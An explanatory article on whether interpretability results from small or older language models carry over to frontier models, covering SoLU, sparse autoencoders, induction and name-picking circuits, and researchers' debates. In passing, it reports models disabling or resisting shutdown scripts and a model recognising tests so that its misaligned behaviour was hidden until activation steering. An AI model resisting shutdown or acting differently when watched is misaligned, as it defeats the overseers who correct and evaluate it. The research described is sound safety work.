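# Does interpretability work on small or older models carry over to frontier models? Softmax linear units and other evidence

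## What is studied, what is deployed, and what could carry over

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these little by little, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a model arrives at its output. Researchers study the parameters and the activations, which are the values the network computes on a given input. Much of the motive is safety. Behavioural tests show what a model does only on the inputs people think to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, argues that researchers need evidence from inside a model to establish that it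 lacks a capability or to find an aim that its output conceals.

Most of the detailed work concerns small models. Some are toy models of one to a few layers, which researchers train to study in full. Others are ordinary language models that are small or old, above all GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit EleutherAI trained for research. Researchers use these models because anyone can download them and run them on cheap machines. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compared 36 Pythia models on a laptop. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are thousands of times larger and also differ in design. Researchers disagree about how much of what they know from the small models holds for the large ones, and about how far a modest design change, such as the activation function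 SoLU that Anthropic tested in 2022, can make a model easier to interpret.

### One token through one block

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same design. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks. Given the input "The capital of France is", it looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector for the token's position. At the last token, "is", each block then adds another vector to this sum, and the running total is called the residual stream.

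A block adds to the stream twice, once from its attention layer and once from its MLP layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After 12 blocks, the vector equals the one from the lookup plus 24 additions. Barez and colleagues treat this additive form as central to interpretability because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components.

Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each block of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. A head computes a query from the vector at "is", and a key and a value from the vector at every position so far. Each query, key and value is a list of 64 numbers. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of 64, and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each position's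 value the head adds to the stream at "is". If the query matches the key at "France" well, the head moves information about France to the end of the sentence.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁ to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to get back to 768:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

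Each of the 3,072 units in the middle is a neuron, and σ is the activation function. GPT-2 uses one called GELU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). It leaves an input of 3 almost unchanged and turns an input of −3 into almost 0. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could only compute a linear map.

Before each of the two steps, a LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by ten therefore doesn't change the result. After the last block, the model scores the final vector against each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. If it predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the highest score.

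### Features, neurons and circuits

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares a model's parameters to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. The parameters determine what the model does, but they are hard to understand without knowing what the activations represent, just as a line of code is hard to understand without knowing what its variables stand for. Activations represent features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is base64" (binary data written in letters and digits). Barez and colleagues require more than correlation. On their definition, turning a feature up or down must also change the behaviour that goes with it.

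Single neurons are the natural place to look for features because the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately, which singles out one coordinate system. For example, take two neurons with inputs (3, −3) and apply ReLU, an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. The result is (3, 0). Now rotate the same input by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, and rotate back afterward. The rotated input is (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the result is (3, −3). Because the result depends on the choice of axes, researchers say that MLP neurons have a *privileged basis*.

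The residual stream has no privileged basis. Apart from the rescaling in LayerNorm, every component that takes input from the stream starts with a matrix multiplication. One could therefore rotate the entire stream, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get the same output from the model. This means there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as the 412th of 768, to be meaningful, and a feature may lie along any direction in the stream.

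A privileged basis makes it plausible that features line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found polysemanticity especially severe in language models.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart. Reading one feature then picks up an error of minus one half from each other feature that is present, which matters little if the features seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features because they contain many nearly perpendicular directions. On this account, the activation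 function encourages a network to reserve a neuron for each feature, and a few important features may get one, but for the rest the benefit of storing more features outweighs that pressure. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

If features overlap, a researcher has to pull them apart after training, and the commonest tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a second, much simpler network, which takes a vector h of activations from the model and computes a longer vector f, from which it then tries to rebuild h:

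f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training penalises both the difference between h and ĥ and the amount of activity in f. For GPT-2 small, an SAE might turn the 768 numbers at one position into 24,576 candidate features. A few dozen of these would be active, perhaps including one for base64. Barez and colleagues report that such features are often much cleaner than neurons, but that many may play no causal part in the model.

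A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable task. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later has "Marie" again. An attention head in an early layer records, at the position of "Curie", that the previous token was "Marie". At the second "Marie", another head, called the induction head, uses that record to find "Curie" and raises the probability of "Curie" as the next token.

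Researchers can test whether these heads contribute to the model's predictions through ablation, which means switching a component off. If they set the induction head's output to zero and the model no longer predicts "Curie", the head contributed to that prediction. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy one activation from the Italian run into the French one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried the information about the country.

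### Old and current designs

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish designs in this detail, so open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have to stand in for them. They are a fair substitute in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites a measurement by the research group Epoch AI that they trail closed models by about four months on average. The right-hand column below describes the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi that documents its models in unusual detail.

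| | GPT-2 small (2019) | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 379 billion, about 24 billion of them active for any one token |
| Blocks; width of residual stream | 12; 768 | 61; 6,144 |
| Activation function | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Attention | Multi-head: 12 heads, each with its own keys and values | Grouped-query: 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values |
| MLP layers | Dense | Dense in the first 3 blocks; then 192 experts, 8 active per token, plus 1 always active |
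| Training after pretraining | None | Further training on curated text, reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning |

Almost every row concerns something that interpretability researchers rely on. SwiGLU multiplies each neuron's value by a second value computed from the same input. In the expert layers, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, so most neurons are not used for a given token. The figures in the report imply that K2-Horizon has about 20 million MLP neurons, compared with 36,864 in GPT-2 small. At a minute per neuron, one person would need about 600 hours to look through GPT-2 small and nearly 170 working years to look through K2-Horizon.

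The difference in training, shown in the last row, matters at least as much. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes GPT-2, which was trained only to predict the next token on millions of web pages. The K2-Horizon developers trained five further versions of their large model, specialising in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to abstain). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the outcome of the model's actions and training favours the successful ones. They then merged the weights of the five versions into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. A circuit for choosing which tool to call has no obvious counterpart in GPT-2, which never had tools.

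K2-Horizon is a conservative design by the standards of 2026. Other developers have altered the residual stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of 1.6 trillion parameters whose stream is four vectors wide, with a small matrix that mixes the four between layers. An early layer's output therefore no longer stays unchanged in the stream for later layers to use. Moonshot AI's launch announcement for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) describes blocks that retrieve the outputs of earlier layers selectively instead of adding them all equally. Researchers must therefore restate the description of GPT-2 small's stream as a sum of 24 additions before they can use it for models like these.

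### Findings, methods and ease of reading

"Interpretability carries over" can mean at least three things. A *finding* carries over if something discovered in one model, such as an induction circuit, also exists in another. A *method* carries over if a tool that produces correct results on one model, such as activation patching, also does so on another. *Ease of reading* carries over if a person can understand about the same share of each model's parts.

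Findings from different models are hard to compare because it is unclear when two circuits count as the same. The third head in the fifth layer of one model need not match the third head in the fifth layer of another, since the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott distinguishes five respects in which components of two models might correspond. At a minimum, they should perform the same function. They might also sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions in the space of weights. Components can match in one respect and differ in another. In Trott's comparison, heads that attend to the previous token emerged after roughly two billion tokens of training in Pythia models of all four sizes he tried, from 14 to 410 million parameters, but their positions varied a good deal more than their timing.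 Researchers who report that a circuit "generalises" should therefore specify in which respect it does.

A method can run without error on a model and still reveal little about it. Researchers can set a neuron to zero in K2-Horizon as easily as in GPT-2, but if the router did not send the token to that neuron's expert, the change will have no effect, and the null result is little evidence of what the neuron does. Barez and colleagues also note that most current techniques for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas the behaviour that people worry about in current models unfolds over long outputs. They add that an intervention that steers one model successfully may fail in another.

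Interpretability is a matter of degree, and measurements of it depend on who is examining the model and for how long. Elhage and colleagues showed people neurons without telling them which model each came from, and counted those for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis. The share was 35% in ordinary models and up to 60% in models with SoLU. A quick hypothesis may be wrong, and a person may be able to interpret some of the remaining neurons by studying them longer. The count also covers only neurons, and would be different for SAE features in the same model.

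Evidence that one of the three carries over is not evidence that the others do. Researchers found induction heads in language models without needing to understand the activations of MLP neurons. Over the same period, Elhage and colleagues reported very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model, despite significant effort. So a circuit can recur across models, and the tools for finding it can work, while most of the neurons around it remain opaque. A method can also carry over when earlier findings do not. For example, an SAE trained on a large model may yield thousands of clear features that GPT-2 small never had.

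## Four views on whether results carry over

Researchers' views on this question fall roughly into four camps. The first expects findings from small models to recur in large ones. The second thinks differences in size and design are too great for findings to carry over. The third cares more about methods than findings, and wants to develop them on problems that matter for current systems. The fourth would rather build models that are easier to interpret. The camps overlap. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has argued for three of the four positions: as a co-author of the SoLU paper in June 2022, in a case for toy models that December, and in his team's change of direction in 2025.

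### Circuits that recur

Nanda argued for studying toy models, and he trained and released twelve of them. They had one to four layers and came in three designs: attention only, GELU and SoLU. Toy models are practical to study because people can read a language model's input and output, and a toy model has little room between the two for anything complicated. In a one-layer model, each neuron's output feeds only into the scores for the next token, so a researcher can work out from the weights which tokens the neuron makes more likely.

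Nanda himself raised the objection that nobody wants to understand a one-layer model for its own sake. The aim is to understand models like GPT-3 and larger, and he saw two ways toy models could help.

One view is that the same circuits recur in larger models. Nanda's example was the induction head, which he and his colleagues at Anthropic found in two-layer models and then in every other model they looked at. Knowing about it later helped researchers understand a more complicated circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to finish a sentence like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". Nanda did not expect exact copies, and several of the open problems he listed are about how a larger model "fixes the bugs" of a smaller one. Induction may misfire when the current token has occurred several times before with a different continuation each time. It may also miss a repetition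 when the tokeniser has split a name in two at one place and kept it whole at another. If a third layer or an MLP layer repairs such faults, the larger model contains the small model's circuit plus some additions, and a researcher can use the small version as a starting point.

The other way is that toy models teach researchers how to analyse a model, including which concepts to use and which tools to trust. Nanda was less sure of this. Work on toy models had clarified attention and taught people to treat the residual stream as the central object, and both lessons seemed to hold for larger models. But he thought toy models could also mislead, and that some techniques that work well on them generalise less well. Understanding was weakest for MLP layers, and he knew of no published example of a fully understood transformer neuron. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a good deal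 of exploration, provided that researchers also tested how much did.

Adam Jermyn, another alignment researcher, made a similar case in 2023, in reply to a question Roman Leventov (2023) posted on the forum LessWrong, *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* Jermyn saw "tons of low-hanging fruit" in toy models and expected at least some lessons from at least some projects to generalise. His examples differ from Nanda's and concern neural networks in general. He wanted to know how a network balances storing more features against the interference between them when they overlap, and which hypotheses about the data an MLP favours before it has much evidence. The answers could apply to a bigger model even if nobody finds the same attention head there, but the bigger model does have to be under the same pressures.

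Anthropic's interpretability team hoped for more than that, suggesting in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that many features and circuits form in any network trained on a similar domain, so lessons from one model give researchers a starting point for studying future ones. The team also warned that everything in the essay was extremely speculative.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI restated this hope to a more sceptical audience. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that doesn't depend on the details of today's models. He argues that as researchers get better at rigorously understanding small models, they may find recurring motifs that they can use to make their methods more efficient. He thinks a fully interpretable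 GPT-1 would teach them a lot about producing an interpretable GPT-2, so a method that can never scale to a frontier model may still be an essential step.

All of this relies heavily on induction heads. They continue repeated sequences, a simple task that helps predict almost any kind of text, so one would expect most models to learn it. Their recurrence is therefore weak evidence that circuits for rarer or more complicated tasks also recur.

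### Size and design

Anticipating the case for toy models, Leventov granted that they could still yield easy results and that the details of a transformer might not matter much for interpretability. He cited SoLU against the second point. If a new activation function can make a model noticeably easier to interpret, a researcher who doesn't know how a frontier model is built has little reason to assume that it can be interpreted like GPT-2.

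The inference is weaker than it looks, because SoLU changed how easily people could read the neurons. Elhage and colleagues did not show that SoLU models lack circuits that ordinary models have. They noticed neurons for famous people and for geographic regions, much like those other researchers had found in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They had also chosen SoLU because they expected it to make neurons clearer. A company that changes its architecture to save memory might affect legibility far less, or might damage it without noticing. Leventov's example supports caution about what a person will be able to read in an unfamiliar design, but it is little evidence of what the model has learned.

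In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott base their argument on model size. Meteorologists do not follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large AI models are complex in the same sense, with huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which is under a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If anyone could achieve that without losing what matters, it would suggest that the model had been needlessly large.

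Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compressing a model into a description of its main features leaves out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Much of a model's size exists to handle those cases, and they are often the dangerous ones. As evidence, they cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The researchers found components that seemed to be responsible, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and they point out that models often behave much the same with entire layers removed.

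Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, rejects the general form of this argument. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he writes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and that they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. This doesn't address the point about length. A better answer is that the point applies to small models too. GPT-2 small takes up about half a gigabyte, which is also too much to fit into a paragraph, yet its induction circuit takes only a few sentences to describe. The compression argument rules out a short account of everything a model of any size does, but it allows short accounts of particular behaviours.

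The edge cases are harder to dismiss, because someone who claims that a model has no hidden aim has to be right about the parts that nobody has explained. A commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a researcher must show that no structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Small models pose the same problem, but their unexplained parts are far smaller and could do far less harm.

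### The argument from secrecy

Leventov had a further reason for thinking that outsiders' results would fail to carry over, and it concerned who gets to see the models. His argument runs as follows:

1. Leading AI companies no longer publish how their models work. OpenAI had stopped giving details by the time he wrote.
2. Interpretability researchers outside these companies therefore work on outdated models.
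3. Their results may not hold for larger models or for new architectures, and SoLU suggests that even minor changes matter.
4. Some safety research also stays private, either because publishing it would be risky or because it refers to secret work on capabilities. Outsiders who don't know of it may repeat it.
5. Without access to this private knowledge, independent safety researchers are mostly ineffective.

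He proposed a "private research space" as a remedy. Independent researchers would sign agreements not to disclose what they learned, not to compete and not to publish freely. In return, a safety lab or group of labs would share its unpublished work with them. He foresaw problems with leaks and with recruiting academics, who need to publish.

He raised a more serious problem in the same post. A company that discovered an architecture to replace the transformer would guard the secret extremely closely, and rumours of it would not reach the safety labs. An independent researcher who joined the safety labs' circle would therefore be no better informed. So the remedy fails in the case where secrecy would most damage interpretability, unless the company that trains the model lets independent researchers in.

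Since 2023, the claim that outsiders have only outdated models has weakened the most. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the closed ones, and developers such as DeepSeek publish their designs, so researchers who still work on GPT-2 small do so by choice. A few developers release much more than weights. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has made its training pipeline fully open. In September 2026 it described how the interpretability company Goodfire had used the pipeline to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and to test fixes, which nobody could do with weights alone.

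The worry about private safety research has held up better. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, observes that AI companies now do more and more of this work. Still, the companies' interpretability teams publish a good deal, some of it in a form that outsiders can use. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. They released the code, along with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These teams also weaken the argument that outsiders' work is ineffective because they study old models. If an outsider finds a circuit in an open model, someone inside a company can check whether the company's best model has it too.

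The argument still holds for outsiders, even well-placed researchers, because they cannot make that check themselves. The DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model, because it always complied once the prompt clearly prioritized shutdown. Another group, Palisade, then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind researchers could only speculate about why, since they had no access to those models.

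Something like Leventov's research space now exists inside OpenAI, though so far on a modest scale. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that OpenAI would host four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Reviewing behavioural tests is very different from studying unpublished architectures. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the pilot gives them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

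### Methods before findings

By 2025 Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. His new standard, according to the summary of an interview Rob Wiblin recorded with him that July, was picking up 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, which would be a real help if other safety techniques filled the gaps. In December his team set out what this meant for their research in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises researchers to begin with a problem whose solution would help AGI go well, which it calls a North Star, and then to choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that shows whether they are getting closer.

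This makes it less important whether any particular finding carries over. The team argues that when a model is far from the systems that will matter, most facts about it have no direct use, and the lasting result is knowledge of which methods work. For example, they studied how models represent whether they know about a given person or place, and they value that study more as evidence that SAEs can uncover unexpected things than for what it revealed about hallucination.

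So they are wary of small models. They think toy models and GPT-2 small are so artificial and so far from the frontier that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks. They don't rule such projects out, but they expect anyone starting one to justify it first with an especially convincing North Star and proxy task. Three years earlier, in 2022, Nanda had instead asked people to explore toy models and test how far the lessons generalised.

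The team's experience with SAEs explains much of the change. The team spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs, and judged each version by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active features. SAEs carried over in the sense that nothing broke when researchers scaled them up to frontier models, but the team could not tell how useful a somewhat lower error was. They learned more by using SAEs for specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, and it mostly did not. SAEs proved more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

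Nanda and colleagues take their model of good practice from Anthropic. When researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on their existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique known as steering. Misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This didn't require a circuit diagram, and SAEs did no better than the simpler technique. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the misaligned behaviour rather than revealing it, but they doubt that this happened.

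Others in the field have moved the same way. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for publicly changing course and said the outcome had been foreseeable. Potts had already urged colleagues to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems that only show off a method. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team has also turned toward present-day safety work.

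Gao objects that methods, like findings, can fail to carry over. He compares some safety techniques to changing settings in broken software until it happens to run. Only someone who understands the fault can predict which changes will bring it back. Nanda and colleagues answer that if AGI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models, so continuing to study the newest ones should work well enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much future models will differ from today's. The more they differ, the more it matters to know why a method works.

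A second complaint is about incentives. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), researchers who look inside models bear all the burdens of doing so and then have to beat methods that never look inside. Work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. This seems a fair description of the risk, but the SAE episode shows that without such a comparison, a capable team can improve a metric for months and be unable to tell whether it is making progress.

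### Architecture as a choice

The other three views take a model's design as given. Elhage and colleagues point out that AI developers design the neural networks they try to reverse-engineer. Many architectures may perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. If so, developers could choose one that is easy to interpret.

They regard SoLU mainly as evidence that such choices exist. They care less about how well its particular results generalise than about the fact that two networks can perform equally well while one is much more readable than the other. They also see some urgency in this, because developers need to know which designs are legible before they start training a frontier model, which may take months or even years.

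Leventov thus relies on the same experiment as Elhage and colleagues, but for the opposite purpose. A model's design affects its legibility, which is bad news for an outsider who must take whatever model a company has built but an opportunity for the company. The proposal depends on the few organisations that train frontier models, and they have other things to optimise. The developers of K2-Horizon, for example, chose SwiGLU.

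Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base architecture on one dataset, and that some of their other design choices may have contributed to the effect. The benefit fell sharply in their largest model, at around 50 billion parameters, and they could not tell whether it would persist with further scaling. Another problem would remain even if every neuron in a large model were perfectly clear. Such a model has millions of neurons, and millions of correct descriptions would not explain what the model as a whole is doing. Someone would still have to organise or summarise them. Elhage and colleagues count this among the major unsolved problems, and Hendrycks and Hiscott share the concern.

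### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the dispute is about strategy, or about what AGI will look like, and no experiment on current models will settle it. But much of it comes down to questions of fact:

- Do circuits from small models recur in large ones? Nanda's original case depends on this more than any other. Induction heads are a single favourable example, and a few more circuits for less basic tasks would strengthen the case a great deal.
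- Do small design changes really alter how legible a model is? Both Leventov's warning and the proposal to design for legibility need the answer to be yes. If SoLU merely moved the confusing features to where people were not looking, both lose their main piece of evidence.
- Is polysemanticity fundamental? If networks perform well because their features overlap, then no activation function will remove the overlap for free, and researchers will have to separate features after training. If it is an accident of certain designs or tools, the trouble people had with neurons in older models may say little about newer ones.
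- Do results survive grouped-query attention and expert layers, or the loss of attention altogether? A state-space model has no attention heads, so it cannot contain an induction head in the original sense. It might still do the same job by other means, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as the same finding.
- Do the tools work at the frontier, on long tasks and hidden aims as well as on single tokens? The pragmatists have the most at stake here, since they have given up the hope of a complete explanation in exchange for methods that are useful now.

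## Whether the same circuits appear in larger models

Nanda's case for toy models relied on the induction head, so the natural test is to trace that circuit, and then a few others, through models of increasing size. Most of the studies below compare transformers of similar design, so the models differ mainly in size.

### Induction heads

The induction circuit that completed "Marie Curie" also works on meaningless text, such as the random sequence "pear seven lamp blue" followed by a repeat that has so far reached "pear seven". The next token should be "lamp", and the circuit's two heads find it as follows:

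1. In an early layer, the previous-token head records at "lamp" that "seven" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "seven". Its keys depend on what the previous-token head recorded, so the query matches the key at "lamp", and the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "lamp".

The procedure works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally takes two attention layers, because step 2 uses the output of step 1.

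In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for induction heads in 34 transformers. Some were toy models of one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and others were ordinary language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with MLP layers, the researchers could not identify the mechanism from the weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. Every standard model with more than one layer formed these heads early in training.

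Olsson and colleagues also make the bolder claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads appeared. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

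The evidence for small models is causal. When the researchers removed the induction heads from toy models without MLP layers, the models lost almost all of their in-context learning. The researchers also changed the architecture so that each key was a blend of the current token's key and the previous one's. This replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this change showed the jump in in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never show.

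Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the larger models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each during training, compared with 200 for the toy models, so two changes that seem simultaneous may have happened at different points. The team raised a rival explanation, that the changes may occur when a model first learns to chain heads across layers. Other chained heads would then appear at the same time, and in a large model they might account for more of the in-context learning.

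Something like this turned out to be true for few-shot learning, an important kind of in-context learning in which the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and then a new case. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate. If researchers extract this encoding and add it to a run without examples, the model will still do the task. Some heads score fairly high as both types, so Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa.

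They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. These results are consistent with the earlier measurements. On the original measure, the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models, though the gap narrowed with size. The results show that a component can be present at every size while its importance changes. Ablating induction heads only in the 70-million-parameter model would have led to the wrong conclusion about few-shot learning in the larger ones.

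### Choosing the right name

Indirect object identification (IOI), the name-picking task that Nanda mentioned, is less basic. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in over 99% of such sentences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked backwards from the output to find out how the model does this. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change affect only chosen paths through the model, so that they could see which later heads depended on it.

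The circuit they found has 26 attention heads and carries out a simple procedure:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that this name has occurred before, and where. A pair of induction heads supplies the same information by another route.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pick up that record and change the queries of the next group of heads so that they attend less to "John".
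3. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The model kept 87% of its preference for "Mary" when every attention head outside the circuit was switched off. The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in between should make it favor the wrong name. With that sentence added, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from under 1%.

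Even so, the account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name-mover heads, performance barely dropped, because eight backup heads took over the copying. A more systematic search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so parts of the model outside the circuit must contribute too. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, which is about three times larger, showed that a few heads again determined the output directly, but some of them did not attend to the names. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a procedure that recovers the main known heads in GPT-2 small in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

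In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. The tasks were IOI, matching a pronoun to a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. The researchers used an automated method to estimate how much each connection in a model mattered, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of performance.

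For IOI they also worked out the circuit of the 160-million-parameter model in detail, then measured how much of the effect passed through each of its steps in the larger models. All the models used the same procedure. At the final step, the heads they had identified generally accounted for more than 70% of the effect. There were smaller differences, such as the 160-million-parameter model lacking the duplicate-token heads found in larger ones. In GPT-2 small, some heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, while heads of the same type in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong one.

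Larger models tended to use more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for IOI and ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. Larger models also have more heads, so the task doesn't necessarily take up a larger share of the model, but the circuit takes more work to describe.

This is the best evidence that a circuit more complicated than induction recurs as models grow. It covers models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, a factor of about 18, all from one family with the same design and dataset. K2-Horizon is more than a hundred times larger than the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit.

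### In what respect the circuits match

Trott's five kinds of correspondence (function, position, timing in training, connections, and region of weight space) help to sort these results. The IOI circuit in Pythia matches well in function and fairly well in timing, since name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes. Its position can change even within one model. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over and the procedure stayed the same, but a researcher who recorded only which heads were involved would have concluded that the circuit had changed.

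Trott's comparison of previous-token heads, which do step 1 of induction, shows the same contrast between timing and position. For each of four Pythia sizes, he used nine training runs with different random starting weights. A single curve fitted to all the runs, with training time as its only input, explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. In larger models, this attention began to rise slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. Yet even in the smallest model, which has only six layers, the heads tended to form in the third layer in some runs and in the fourth in others. Trott measured where the heads attended but did not test what they contributed to the output.

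The regular timing may reflect the data more than the models. Tigges and colleagues point out that all Pythia models train on the same text. If models learn the most useful common patterns first, they will learn them at about the same time whatever their size. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that induction and previous-token heads also formed within the first 2% of training in three models of different designs, each with about a billion parameters.

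The same three models used different circuits for tasks that combine several simpler steps. According to the paper, if this holds at 70 billion parameters and above, a circuit found in one company's model will not transfer to another's, and each frontier model will need its own analysis. The paper also suggests that broader regularities might survive, such as a tendency for models of one type to build complicated circuits on top of previous-token heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) likewise found that the type of attention was a better predictor than model size of how widely a circuit spread across heads.

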